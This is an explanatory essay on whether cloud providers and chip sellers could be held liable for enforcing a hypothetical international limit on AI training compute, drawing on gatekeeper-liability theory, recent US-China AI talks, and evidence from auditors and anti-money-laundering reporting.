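# Gatekeeper liability for cloud providers and chip vendors under AI agreements

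## Gatekeepers, computing power and AI agreements

Gatekeeper liability punishes a firm for failing to stop or report someone else's wrongdoing. It is best known from finance, where banks and auditors answer for some of their clients' misdeeds. Governments could apply it to firms that rent out or sell the computing power used for advanced AI. They could do so to enforce an AI agreement, meaning an international agreement that limits the development of advanced AI or sets conditions on it. No binding AI agreement exists yet, so the case that follows is invented.

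Suppose that a group of states requires a licence to train an AI model with more than 10^24 floating-point operations (FLOP). Training produces a model by repeatedly adjusting its internal numbers using a large body of data. One FLOP is a single arithmetic operation, such as a multiplication, and the total used in training is a common measure of a model's scale. A company with a dozen employees and no licence wants to exceed the limit. It owns no suitable chips, so it rents 1,000 from a cloud provider for thirty days, which costs $1.8 million at an assumed price of $2.50 per chip per hour. The regulator finds out two months after the run ends. By then the company has spent its money, its founders have left the country, and copies of the model are on machines that nobody can trace.

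A fine against that company would be worth very little. The cloud provider has buildings, revenue and a reputation to lose, and it could have turned the customer away before any computation began.

### What makes a firm a gatekeeper

The provider in this case is a gatekeeper, a firm that supplies something the wrongdoer needs and can refuse to supply it. The developer that breaks the rule is the primary violator, though in other cases the primary violator is a state. Gatekeeper liability means penalizing the gatekeeper for failing to prevent or report its customer's violation.

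A gatekeeper's refusal matters only if the wrongdoer cannot easily get the same thing elsewhere. The company's office landlord could also refuse to supply it, but the founders would rent another office or work from home. This is one of the conditions that the legal scholar Reinier Kraakman set out in the 1980s for deciding when penalties on gatekeepers are worthwhile.

A whistleblower, such as an engineer at the company who writes to the regulator, is a little like a gatekeeper. She may know far more than the cloud provider about what the chips are computing, but she cannot switch them off. The law also usually protects or pays whistleblowers for coming forward, whereas it penalizes gatekeepers for keeping quiet. Some gatekeepers must report violations as well as refuse to assist them, which makes their role partly that of a whistleblower.

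If a technician at a cloud provider secretly lent the cluster to a friend, many legal systems would hold the provider responsible even if its managers had not been careless, because an employer directs its staff's work and can discipline or dismiss them. The provider has no such authority over a customer. It can ask questions, decline the contract or cut off the service, so a gatekeeper's penalty is usually for its own failure to do one of those things.

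An accomplice shares the offender's aim. If a manager at a cloud provider wanted a forbidden model to exist and booked the cluster under a false name to hide it, he would be helping to commit the offence, and the ordinary law on aiding a crime would cover him. The typical gatekeeper wants the rental income and has no opinion about the model. Gatekeeper liability targets this indifference by making it more expensive to ignore what customers are doing than to check. The distinction is blurred in practice, since a provider that has been told exactly what the cluster is for and signs the contract anyway is somewhat closer to being an accomplice.

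### The firms that supply computing power

The chips in the example are accelerators, which are chips built for the arithmetic of training and running AI models; Nvidia's graphics processors (GPUs) are the familiar kind. A rough calculation gives a sense of why a developer cannot do without somebody else's supply of them. The computing power that goes into a training run is approximately

$$C = N \times p \times u \times t$$

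where *N* is the number of accelerators, *p* the peak speed of each, *u* the fraction of that speed that the run achieves in practice, and *t* the time in seconds. Take a peak speed of 10^15 FLOP per second, which is about right for an Nvidia H100, and a utilisation of 40 per cent. A single chip would then need about 80 years to reach 10^24 FLOP. A thousand chips get there in a little under thirty days, which is why the company in the example rented what it did.

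The chips also have to work together. In the most common arrangement, each chip processes a share of the data, and after every step they combine their corrections to the model before starting the next. Slow connections delay the whole cluster, so the chips normally sit close together on a fast, specialised network. A thousand H100s with their servers draw more than a megawatt of electricity, nearly all of which turns into heat that has to be removed, so a cluster of this size can't be housed in an office.

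The firms that supply these things are of three kinds.

- **Cloud providers** rent out accelerators over a network, by the hour or under longer contracts. The largest are the hyperscalers, the few companies that run cloud computing at the greatest scale, such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google. Smaller clouds, CoreWeave and Lambda among them, rent out much the same hardware.
- **Data-centre operators** house and run computing hardware, whether or not they own the chips. Many of them, Equinix for example, provide the building, the power and the cooling to a customer that brings its own machines.
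- **Accelerator sellers** supply the chips themselves. Nvidia is the best known, and its products often reach the final buyer through server makers and distributors.

A developer that avoids cloud providers still has to deal with other gatekeepers. If the company in the example had bought its thousand chips, it would have dealt with a seller and very probably a data-centre operator, because it would have needed somewhere to run them.

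The categories overlap, which matters for liability when a cloud provider is also an AI developer. Google designs accelerators, runs its own data centres, rents capacity to outsiders and trains its own frontier models. When such a company trains a model on its own hardware, no separate provider controls its access to the chips. A penalty for failing to refuse service then adds nothing to a penalty for the violation, and a regulator would have to deal with the company directly as the primary violator.

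### From a promise between states to a duty on a firm

An international agreement binds the states that join it. Cloud providers are not parties to it, and a promise between governments does not normally give anyone grounds to fine them. Several steps must all work before the agreement affects what a provider sells and to whom.

The state first has to implement the agreement in national law. For the hypothetical agreement, its parliament might make it an offence to train a model above 10^24 FLOP without a licence, and a separate offence to supply the computing power without certain checks. A regulator then has to specify which customers firms must check, what records they must keep, whom they must notify, and what happens if they do not comply. Firms add questions to their sign-up process and a termination clause to their contracts. The agreement finally affects the customer, who has to state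 on a form what the cluster is for and may have the order declined.

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, has a complete chain of this sort. Congress passed an implementing statute in 1998. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US agency that controls exports of dual-use goods (those with both civilian and military uses), administers the rules that require American chemical companies to file declarations and admit international inspectors. The parallel is imperfect because a chemical company mostly declares what it makes itself, while a cloud provider would have to judge what its customers are doing.

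A chain like this can fail at any link, and some failures are hard to see from abroad. A government can sign an agreement and never pass laws to implement it. It can also pass the laws but leave the regulator with six staff and no access to the data centres, in which case the laws still look adequate to the other parties.

An AI agreement would also depend on companies reporting to their own governments. Paul Triolo, who works on China and technology policy at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, made this point about an arrangement for sharing warnings of serious AI incidents, which is much more modest than a limit on training. He told VOA, the US government's international broadcaster, that Washington and Beijing would each first need a domestic system requiring its major AI companies to report such incidents. Only then could the two governments agree on a threshold for notifying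 each other, and Triolo expected that they would need dedicated technical staff to do it. A shared limit on training would require a good deal more domestic law, because the regulator would have to learn about a training run in time to refuse it.

### What the United States and China have agreed

Any agreement that limited advanced AI worldwide would need to include the United States and China. In September 2026 they got as far as structured talks. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), a report from the state news agency Xinhua, places the talks alongside trade consultations. Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* reports that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng had met to create the dialogue.

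The results came out in a White House fact sheet on Xi Jinping's state visit later that month. The two countries set up a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" ("super intelligence" is the Trump administration's preferred name for AI), with the next exchange due by November, and agreed on a channel for the governments to contact each other about incidents. Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear what kind of incident would justify using the channel or what each side would have to disclose.

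The dialogue's stated purpose is narrow. In *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, Stan (2026) quotes the White House as saying it is to "exchange views on risks and benefits". She also quotes Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, who wrote that the dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". According to VOA, Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, thought the September results might already be close to the most the relationship could bear.

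Whether the November exchange took place is harder to establish. Analysts had expected it around the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen, where Trump and Xi met on 19 November. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), citing Xinhua, reports that Xi called on both countries to coordinate against the safety risks of AI and keep it under human control. Bessent was more specific the next day, describing an understanding that AI should not launch major military operations on its own, according to a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). That understanding rests on his account. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that it appears in none of the written statements that followed the meeting, and TechRadar's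 *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor it.

The presidents' meeting does not seem to have counted as the promised round of the dialogue. On 24 November, *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), an opinion article in the Chinese business publication Caixin, still described the next dialogue as planned for that month. A Taiwanese news report, UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, says both sides had confirmed 27 November as the date, but officials were still settling the agenda and participants. No public report confirms that the teams met that day or postponed the meeting.

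The answer makes no immediate difference to cloud providers and chip sellers. The dialogue obliges two governments to talk, and the channel obliges them, at most, to contact each other after something has gone wrong. Analysts gave VOA examples such as an AI agent that breaks into another country's websites, or an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. An unlicensed training run that goes smoothly would not be an incident. Neither arrangement sets a limit on training that a customer could break, or requires suppliers to check, refuse or report anyone. Even Gilad Abiri's proposal in Caixin covers what developers should have to do before they release a system, so it would apply to a supplier's customers rather than the supplier. A US rule of 16 November 2026 does restrict Chinese access to advanced chips over a network, but Washington issued it alone and, as Global Times reports,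 two Chinese ministries oppose it.

The evidence on how gatekeepers behave therefore has to come from other fields, chiefly banking, auditing and United States export controls. This evidence is useful but biased, because in those fields a state generally punishes gatekeepers to enforce rules it wants enforced for its own reasons. Under an AI agreement, a state would be keeping a promise to other states, some of them rivals, and the customer it had to stop might be one of its own most valued companies.

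Whether a gatekeeper will help stop a violation depends on who can punish it and whether that authority wants the violation stopped. In the invented case, if the government where the cloud provider operates dislikes the unlicensed run as much as its treaty partners do, a credible threat of a fine may be enough to make the provider ask its questions and turn the customer away. But if the same dozen employees are working quietly for that government's defence ministry, the government will not fine the provider under the same statute, and may well order it to keep the cluster running and say nothing. If the accelerators came from abroad, a second government has some power over their seller and may want a different outcome.

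## When it makes sense to punish a third party

Governments normally try to stop violations by punishing the violators. If they also punish cloud providers, the regulator has a second group of firms to supervise, and every honest customer has to answer the provider's questions. Gatekeeper liability is therefore justified only if punishing violators alone leaves too many violations and the gatekeeper can prevent some of them.

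In *Gatekeepers*, Kraakman (1986) asked when the law should penalize people who are not the main wrongdoers or beneficiaries but might have prevented the misconduct. His examples included accountants and lawyers whose clients commit fraud, and proposals to penalize employers who hire illegal immigrants.

### Kraakman's four conditions

Kraakman's conditions have a precise wording, which Zittrain (2006), in *A History of Online Gatekeeping*, reproduces. The first is "serious misconduct that practicable penalties cannot deter". A fine deters a violator who thinks only about money if

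$$p \times \min(F, A) > G$$

where *p* is the chance of punishment, *F* the fine, *A* whatever the violator has left to lose, and *G* the gain from the violation. Suppose that the company in the invented case has $200,000 left after paying for its cluster, and that the regulator catches half of all violators. Even a billion-dollar fine then has an expected cost to the company of only $100,000. If the founders think the model will be worth $5 million, no fine will stop them. Lawyers call such a violator judgment-proof, meaning too poor to pay the penalty that would deter it.

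A government could threaten the founders with prison instead. Huang's University of Chicago dissertation chapter, *Gatekeepers as Precaution Takers*, gives two general reasons why harsher penalties don't solve the problem. Penalties other than fines are costly to impose, and some harsher penalties must be saved for worse offences. If training at 10^24 FLOP without a licence already carried the maximum sentence, a developer who had decided to break the limit would face no further penalty for using even more compute.

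The second condition is "missing or inadequate private gatekeeping incentives". If cloud providers already turned away unlicensed developers for their own reasons, a penalty would add expense with little benefit. The legal scholar Stephen Choi argued in *Market Lessons For Gatekeepers* that contracts alone should often give certifiers, who vouch for a product's quality to its buyers, enough incentive to screen carefully. A certifier's name is valuable only while buyers trust it. Cloud providers lack this incentive because they don't vouch for the models developed on their chips, and customers don't choose a model based on who rented out the chips.

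Huang states Kraakman's condition almost in reverse, requiring that gatekeepers already have some incentive to act, because motivated firms need less policing. The two versions are compatible for firms that are partly willing to act, since their incentive falls short but little pressure is needed to make up the difference. A firm that is already fully willing needs no pressure, so it doesn't meet Kraakman's condition.

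The third condition requires gatekeepers "who can and will prevent misconduct reliably", whatever the wrongdoers want and whatever else the market offers them. The market alternatives make this condition hard to meet. Suppose that ten providers each spot and refuse 90 per cent of unlicensed training runs, and that a determined customer tries them one after another. If their decisions are independent, the chance that all ten refuse is 0.9^10, or about 35 per cent, so the customer gets its cluster roughly two times in three. The customer's true chance might be lower, because the same suspicious detail could alert every provider. It is much higher if one of the ten does not check at all. Kraakman (1998) returned to this point in *Vicarious and Corporate Civil Liability*, writing that success against intentional misconduct depends largely on how easily wrongdoers can contract around the honest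 gatekeepers.

The last condition is "gatekeepers whom legal rules can induce to detect misconduct at reasonable cost". Detection is a separate problem from prevention, since a provider may be able to switch off a cluster but not know that it should. According to Zittrain, Kraakman also took into account the burden on innocent third parties, including the friction that the duty creates in a gatekeeper's other relationships. For example, a university lab might wait three weeks for approval to run a lawful experiment because its provider is checking for violations by others.

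### Bouncers and chaperones

Kraakman divided gatekeepers by the kind of contact they have with the people they might stop. In Zittrain's simplified account, a bouncer refuses to deal with people who fail a simple test. A chaperone has a deep, continuing relationship with a client and can watch and influence what the client does.

A chip seller can prevent misuse mainly at the point of sale, where it can check the buyer's name against a list, ask for a licence and refuse to ship. After the chips ship, the buyer can move them, resell them or use them for something other than the use it declared. The seller's remaining leverage is that it can withhold any repairs and software support the buyer still wants.

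A cloud rental starts the same way, at the sign-up page, but the provider keeps the chips. If the provider becomes suspicious on day ten of the invented company's thirty-day run and cuts off service, the run stops at about a third of the limit. The customer may have saved a copy of the partly trained model and could try to finish training it elsewhere, but would need a second provider. A chip seller that becomes suspicious ten days after delivery can do little except tell the authorities.

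A cloud provider still sees much less of its customers' business than an auditor does. Auditors read their clients' books as part of the service, whereas cloud customers pay to use machines in private. Zittrain discusses two American defamation cases that show what can happen when the law asks such a firm to supervise its customers. In 1991 a court treated the online service CompuServe as a passive distributor of a newsletter that a subscriber had uploaded, and CompuServe won. In 1995 another court held its competitor Prodigy to the stricter standard for publishers because Prodigy screened its message boards for objectionable posts. The second court acknowledged that Prodigy might prefer to become more passive in future. Congress later overrode the decision by statute, but a cloud provider would face the same incentive. If monitoring customers exposes it to more liability than not monitoring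 them, it has a reason to check their identities when they sign up and ignore what they do afterwards. How much a supplier must know before it becomes liable therefore affects whether a cloud provider acts as a chaperone at all.

### What liability does to the price

A gatekeeper that expects to pay fines will charge its customers for them. *Gatekeeper Liability* (Hamdani 2003) shows that when some customers intend to break the law and others don't, the higher price can drive away the law-abiding customers rather than the wrongdoers.

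Some invented numbers make the mechanism easier to follow. A provider rents out clusters at $1.8 million each. One customer in a hundred is an unlicensed developer, the regulator catches half of these, and the provider pays a $20 million fine for each one caught. If the provider cannot tell its customers apart, its expected fine per customer is

$$0.01 \times 0.5 \times \$20\text{ million} = \$100{,}000$$

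In a competitive market, the price rises to about $1.9 million. A biology lab that values its project at $1.85 million drops out. The unlicensed developer, which expects to make $5 million, pays the higher price and stays.

If the higher price drives away twenty of the ninety-nine honest customers, the violator is one of the eighty who remain, the expected fine per customer rises to $125,000, and the price has to rise again. Hamdani warned that, in the extreme case, liability may drive out only the law-abiding clients.

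But he noted that liability also gives gatekeepers a reason to monitor clients, which counteracts this effect. Suppose the same provider can spend $10,000 checking each applicant and that the check catches four out of five violators. The expected fine falls to roughly $20,000 per customer, so the total burden is about $30,000 instead of $100,000. A provider that checks can therefore undercut one that doesn't, and it refuses most violators instead of charging them more.

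Which effect is stronger depends on how well a check separates the two kinds of customer relative to its cost. If the $10,000 check caught only one violator in twenty, it would save the provider about $5,000 in expected fines, and the provider would do better to skip it and raise its price. A larger fine therefore gives providers more reason to use a good check, but where no good check exists, it mostly makes computing power more expensive for everyone.

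Chip sellers have less chance to monitor, so the price effect matters more for them. In *Manufacturer Liability for Harms Caused by Consumers to Others*, Hay and Spier (2003) studied a related rule that makes a manufacturer cover the damages a buyer is too poor to pay. When buyers differ in wealth, the rule makes some subsidize others and leads the manufacturer to add too many safety features. When the buyers willing to pay most also cause more or less harm than the rest, the rule distorts how much is sold. In either case, they found, it may be better to hold only the buyer liable. One of their applications is guns, which, like accelerators, leave the manufacturer's control when sold. The comparison is limited because their model concerns compensation for harm, while a state enforcing an AI agreement would be more interested in preventing the run.

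### Large firms as enforcers

Kraakman's gatekeepers were mainly professionals such as lawyers and accountants. *The New Gatekeepers* (2020), by the law professor Rory Van Loo, describes a broader practice in which American regulators make large companies police other businesses. According to Van Loo, these companies must write contracts that reserve a right to inspect the third party, and must pressure or punish it when they find a violation. Their role goes well beyond refusing service and resembles that of a small regulator.

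Van Loo's companion article, *The Revival of Respondeat Superior and Evolution of Gatekeeper Liability*, describes how widely the law uses gatekeeper liability. Respondeat superior is the old doctrine that an employer is liable for its employees' wrongs. Van Loo argues that large companies can also be liable when they outsource work, though many people believe otherwise. A bank might use an independent call centre, for example, or an oil company might hire a drilling contractor. In environmental, employment, consumer-protection and discrimination law, he argues, large companies become liable if they fail to enforce the rules against third parties.

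This makes a duty on hyperscalers look less novel. They already write standard contracts for very large numbers of customers, and adding an inspection clause would be cheap. But a bank that inspects its call centre is the customer and can threaten to take its money elsewhere, whereas a cloud provider would lose revenue by cutting off a developer. Van Loo's closest example is the technology platform that polices app developers, since both sides earn money from the arrangement.

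Van Loo also warns that a badly designed scheme creates "an expansive area of unaccountable authority". For example, a hyperscaler that trains its own models could use an inspection clause to look into its competitors' work, and a power to refuse service on suspicion to delay them. A developer could normally appeal a government agency's refusal, but might have no way to appeal a cloud provider's. A duty of this kind would need at least to allow appeals to the regulator and to separate the staff who check customers from those who build models.

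### Objections and repairs

The usual complaint about gatekeepers is that the client pays them. Eckstein and Shapira's *Compliance Gatekeepers* examines outside experts whom companies hire to help them comply with the law, and who have a commercial incentive not to be too strict. The paper proposes that prosecutors stop treating companies leniently for relying on such experts unless the experts face a real threat of liability, or at least have to work transparently.

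The larger the customer, the harder it is for a cloud provider to refuse its business. A $1.8 million contract is negligible to a hyperscaler but significant to a small provider with thirty customers of that size, and hardly any firm would find it easy to refuse a developer that rents a whole data centre. One remedy is to scale the penalty with the revenue the provider earns from the client. *Strict Liability for Gatekeepers* (Partnoy, 2004) describes a proposal by the law professor John Coffee to make gatekeepers act as insurers, with their liability capped at a multiple of the highest annual revenue they had recently received from the client.

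Even a firm with every reason to refuse must act through its employees. Suppose a saleswoman at the provider earns a 2 per cent commission. She gets $36,000 when the company in the invented case signs, and she may be working somewhere else by the time the provider is fined. The provider can delay her commission or give its compliance staff a veto, but the penalties an employer can impose are limited. Kraakman summarizes an argument by the economists Mitchell Polinsky and Steven Shavell that, where the harm is large, a firm may be unable to punish its staff severely enough, so the state may have to penalize them personally.

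A third weakness appears when several gatekeepers deal with the same violator. Andrew Tuch pointed out in *Multiple Gatekeepers* that the theory had generally assumed a single gatekeeper, whereas a business deal involves lawyers, bankers and accountants. Similarly, the company in the invented case could rent a thousand chips from one provider for fifteen days, save the half-trained model, and rent another thousand from a second provider for fifteen more. Each provider would see about 5 × 10^23 FLOP, half the limit, and both could honestly say they had supplied nothing illegal.

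Neither provider can fix this by being more careful with its own records, but somebody who saw both sets could. *The Limits of Gatekeeper Liability* (Tuch, 2017) describes a duty that would help, proposed by Stavros Gadinis and Colby Mangels and modelled on anti-money-laundering rules. Gatekeepers would have to report suspected wrongdoing by their clients to regulators, on top of their existing liability. The new duty would not require them to do anything else to disrupt the wrongdoing. Tuch supports the idea and suggests extending it to deal with gaps between gatekeepers. Its weakness for training runs is that regulators may act on reports too late. A fraud investigator can reasonably open a report three months later, but a thirty-day run would be over by then.

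The choice between reporting and refusing also changes how gatekeepers respond to the rest of the enforcement system. Huang considers a government that catches fewer wrongdoers but punishes each one more heavily, so that overall deterrence stays the same. Gatekeepers with a duty to block wrongdoing then become less careful, because fewer violations come to light and gatekeepers are less likely to get caught for missing them. The heavier sentence doesn't help them deter wrongdoers, because a wrongdoer who is blocked before committing the offence never faces it, unless the law punishes attempts. Gatekeepers with a duty to report could become either more or less careful. They too are less likely to get caught, but their reports now expose wrongdoers to heavier punishment, which keeps wrongdoers away from them.

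A state enforcing an AI agreement could easily make this mistake. If secret training runs are hard to discover afterwards, the state may be tempted to punish the few developers it catches very severely. Huang's analysis implies that this would weaken the providers' incentive to refuse service. Making it an offence to seek a cluster for an unlicensed run would remove much of the problem.

Penalties can also make gatekeepers too careful. Huang describes banks racing to tighten their checks, each trying to push launderers towards its competitors, until all of them spend more on the checks than they are worth. Some banks have left Caribbean countries altogether. Cloud providers could similarly refuse every small or foreign customer that wanted a large cluster. American law largely protects company directors from liability because they, too, might otherwise become too cautious or refuse to serve.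 Hamdani and Kraakman (2006), in *Rewarding Directors*, considered rewards as a way around this dilemma.

A reward could work for computing power too. If the regulator paid a provider $500,000 for each report that exposed an unlicensed run, the provider would no longer lose money by refusing the customer, and it would have less reason to hide violations it found among its customers. But a provider might let a suspicious customer begin a run to have a stronger case to report, and a flat payment would hardly interest a firm whose largest customer brings in a thousand times as much. Rewards seem best suited to encouraging reports about small customers, with penalties reserved for providers that ignored obvious signs of a violation.

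Both methods leave the regulator dependent on the firm it is supervising. *Private Monitoring of Gatekeepers*, an article on immigration enforcement, calls this the "monitoring paradox," in which the skills that make a private party useful as a gatekeeper also help it evade its duties. The cloud provider holds the usage records that would show whether it had ignored violations. The article proposes that other private parties monitor the gatekeepers. Providers that had lost a customer to a laxer firm would be obvious candidates, though they would also have a motive to make false accusations.

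### Testing the conditions on the rented cluster

Tuch cautions that any gatekeeper regime has to be better than punishing the wrongdoers directly, and that whether it is depends on many conditions that are hard to establish. The invented case assumes some of these conditions, so it makes them look easier to establish than they are.

The story assumes both parts of the first condition, that the misconduct is serious and that direct penalties fail to deter it. Crossing 10^24 FLOP is serious misconduct because the states in the story agreed that it is. Direct penalties fail because the company spends its money and the founders leave the country. Real developers of this size might have wealthy investors whom the law could reach, or founders with families and houses who would take a prison sentence seriously. A large developer has billions of dollars to lose, so the argument that there is no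 money to take doesn't apply to it. Testing the condition requires evidence about who would be tempted to break the limit and what they own.

The second condition is better supported. A provider earns fees from almost any paying customer, while other people bear the risk from the customer's model. As *Reluctant Guardians* (2015) observes of accountants, lawyers and bankers, intermediaries exist mainly to sell services, not to detect misconduct. A provider might still refuse a customer for fear of scandal or an unpaid bill. A survey of what providers already check voluntarily would give good evidence of whether such motives are strong enough.

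The customer in the story is easy to detect at reasonable cost only because a dozen people with no licence are asking for a thousand accelerators. One question would expose them if they answered truthfully, but they could say that they were simulating proteins, or rent 250 chips through each of four shell companies. Spier and Van Loo (2025) argue that automated monitoring has weakened the economic case for shielding online platforms from liability. It is unclear how far this argument applies to cloud providers, because a platform can scan posts that its users publish, while a cloud customer expects its data and code to stay private. The 80 per cent success rate in the pricing example is hypothetical. A policy would need to be based on a real rate and on the number of honest customers that the same check turned away.

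The third condition needs the most evidence. The provider can stop the run by disconnecting its machines, but the story includes only one provider. Whether a refusal prevents the run or only delays it depends on how many other firms could supply a thousand connected accelerators, how many of those firms are outside the agreement, and whether the company could buy second-hand chips. Kraakman's phrase also requires that gatekeepers *will* act, which reasoning about incentives cannot establish. The best available evidence is how auditors and banks have behaved after decades under similar duties.

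## How auditors and banks have performed as gatekeepers

American law has required listed companies to hire outside auditors since the 1930s and banks to report suspicious transactions since the 1990s. Auditors and banks both earn their money from the clients they must monitor, as a cloud provider would.

### Enron's auditor and the reforms of 2002

Enron, an energy-trading company, hid debts and inflated its profits through partnerships that its finance chief ran. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, approved the accounts. In 2000 Enron paid Andersen about $25 million for the audit and slightly more for consulting and other work, so Andersen risked losing both fees if it challenged the accounts. Enron went bankrupt in December 2001. In 2002 a jury convicted Andersen of obstructing justice because its staff had shredded Enron documents as the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) began to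 investigate. The Supreme Court unanimously overturned the conviction in 2005, but by then Andersen had lost its clients and nearly all its staff.

Andersen's record fits poorly with Choi's argument that certifiers will protect their reputations. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2009) cites research showing that outsiders knew before Enron's collapse that Andersen's auditing had deteriorated, yet the firm had not lost market share. Andersen had also promoted a partner whom the SEC had suspended for his conduct in an earlier scandal at Waste Management.

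Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. The act created a regulator to inspect audit firms and stopped auditors from selling most kinds of consulting to the companies they audit. It also moved the choice of auditor from managers to a committee of independent directors. A new professional standard the same year gave auditors more responsibility for looking for fraud.

### Who exposes corporate fraud

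Dyck and colleagues tried to measure how much of this work auditors do. They started with 2,171 shareholder class actions filed in the United States from 1996 to 2004 and kept only those against domestic companies with at least $750 million in assets. They then excluded suits that were dismissed or settled for less than $3 million, along with a few other types, which left 216 cases. Almost all such suits end in settlements without an admission of guilt, so these are, strictly speaking, alleged frauds.

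For each case, the researchers read about 800 news articles to find out who had started the exposure. A research assistant and at least one of the researchers coded every case separately, and the researchers coded them all again a year later. For Enron, they credited the Texas edition of the *Wall Street Journal*, not Sherron Watkins, the employee whom the press called the whistleblower. As a check, they looked at share prices, which fell by an average of 20 per cent in the two days around the dates they had picked.

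Of the 152 frauds that companies did not disclose themselves, auditors exposed 10.5 per cent. Employees exposed 17 per cent, short sellers (investors who profit when a share price falls) 14.5 per cent, and journalists and industry regulators 13 per cent each. Giving more weight to frauds with larger fines and settlements lowers the auditors' share to 7 per cent.

The auditors' share rose from 6 per cent to 24 per cent after the reforms of 2002. Dyck and colleagues link this to the new auditing standard. But a before-and-after comparison can't separate the standard's effect from that of Sarbanes-Oxley or the general alarm after Enron, when any auditor would have looked harder at the books.

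Auditors had good commercial reasons to keep quiet. Half of those who exposed a fraud lost the client within the year or shortly afterwards, compared with about 15 per cent of auditors whose client's fraud was exposed by someone else. In nine out of ten cases where the auditor exposed the fraud and then left, the client ended the relationship. Exposing a fraud also brought no statistically significant gain in new business. Having many fraudulent clients hurt an auditor's chances of winning new ones, so auditors had a reason to avoid dishonest companies but little reason to expose one they had already taken on.

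The compliance advisers Eckstein and Shapira studied want to appear strict to the public but lenient to the managers who hire them. A cloud provider that reported a customer mid-contract would face the same conflict, because other developers would be unlikely to choose it for its willingness to report them.

Money seems to make individuals more willing to expose fraud. Under the False Claims Act, a person who exposes fraud against the US government can collect 15 to 30 per cent of the money it recovers. Dyck and colleagues found that employees exposed 41 per cent of the frauds in healthcare, where the government pays many of the bills, and 14 per cent elsewhere. The share of frivolous suits was no higher in healthcare. Of the employee whistleblowers who were named, 82 per cent said they had lost their jobs, resigned under pressure or had their duties significantly changed. These findings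 suggest that an AI agreement should pay a cloud provider's engineers for information as well as threaten their employer with liability.

However, the 10.5 per cent is a poor measure of whether auditing works, because it leaves out cases where an auditor made a client correct its accounts before publication. Commercial and investment banks exposed none of the 152 frauds, but they may have quietly turned away companies they distrusted, as gatekeepers are supposed to do. Dyck and colleagues acknowledge that their data cannot measure prevention.

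### What a bank does with a suspicious deposit

Suppose a restaurant owner deposits $9,500 in cash on three consecutive days. A deposit above $10,000 would oblige the bank to file a currency transaction report, even if it looked innocent. Splitting cash to stay below this threshold, called smurfing, is common, so the bank's software flags the pattern. An employee then compares the deposits with what the bank knows about the restaurant. If she finds a good explanation, she records it and closes the alert. If she doesn't, the bank files a suspicious activity report, normally within thirty days. The duty to file this report generally applies to amounts of $5,000 or more.

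A bank's suspicious activity report goes to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a bureau of the US Treasury, which adds it to a database that investigators can search. The bank must not tell the customer about the report. It doesn't have to close the account, and the money may have moved long before anyone reads the report.

The law leaves "suspicious" vague on purpose. Takáts (2006), in *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"*, explains that launderers can work around a fixed rule such as the $10,000 threshold, whereas a vague rule leaves them unsure what banks will report and forces banks to keep learning how laundering is done.

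Banks and other businesses filed 4.8 million suspicious activity reports in fiscal year 2025, or about 13,000 a day, up from 4.3 million in 2022, according to FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026). They also filed 21.5 million currency transaction reports in fiscal year 2025.

It is hard to establish how many suspicious activity reports investigators use. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found in *Bank Secrecy Act* (2022) that law enforcement agencies usually don't track how useful the reports are. Congress had told the Justice Department to supply arrest and conviction rates linked to the reports, but the department had not yet done so, according to American Banker's *Justice Department must say what it does with SARs, GAO says*.

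Reg Report's *Report recommends raising threshold for filing cash transaction reports* (2024) cites GAO's finding that agencies opened about 5.4 per cent of currency transaction reports through FinCEN's search portal between 2014 and 2023. This figure can't be applied to suspicious activity reports, since a currency report requires no suspicion. It may be too low even for currency reports, because agencies also search through their own systems. In 2025, they ran more than 61 million searches that way and 2.5 million through the portal.

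Tax investigators keep better records. In 2025 the criminal investigation branch of the Internal Revenue Service opened 88.6 per cent of its cases on people who already had at least one report of any kind in FinCEN's database, but only 11.7 per cent of its investigations began with a report. The first figure can overstate how useful the reports are, because many people who handle a lot of cash will have one on file whether or not it helps anyone. The second is better evidence of what investigators would have missed without the reports, though it leaves out cases that were already under way and would have failed without one.

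### How much criminal money is stopped

The best-known estimate, published by the UN Office on Drugs and Crime in 2011, is that authorities worldwide seize or freeze well below 1 per cent of laundered criminal proceeds, and probably around 0.2 per cent. Ronald Pol argued in 2020 that anti-money-laundering policy affects less than 0.1 per cent of criminal finances. On these figures, banks are almost entirely ineffective as gatekeepers.

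These fractions are uncertain because nobody knows the total amount of criminal money, but a rate below 1 per cent is poor under any plausible total. Takáts cites an FBI estimate that criminals launder between $600 billion and $1.5 trillion a year worldwide. He also cites estimates for the United States in 2000 that put criminal earnings at 2.3 per cent of GDP, excluding tax evasion, and tax evasion at a further 5.6 per cent. With GDP at roughly $10 trillion, seizing $1 billion would have intercepted about 0.4 per cent of the money if tax evasion is excluded and 0.13 per cent if it is included.

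Authorities freeze a much larger share of criminal money when someone reports the crime quickly. FinCEN runs a programme that helps victims of online fraud recover money sent abroad. Victims and their banks reported $362.6 million to it in 2025, and its foreign partners froze about half. These victims knew about the crime and had good reason to report it. An unlicensed training run might have no victim to notice and report it, which would make it more like ordinary laundering.

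Defenders of the system say it shouldn't be judged by how much money it intercepts, because deterred criminals leave no money to seize. Launderers charge their clients 5 to 15 per cent of the sum, according to the studies Takáts cites. A drug dealer with $1 million to clean would pay $50,000 to $150,000 even if banks intercept none of it. Part of that fee presumably exists because banks ask questions, and it makes the underlying crime less profitable.

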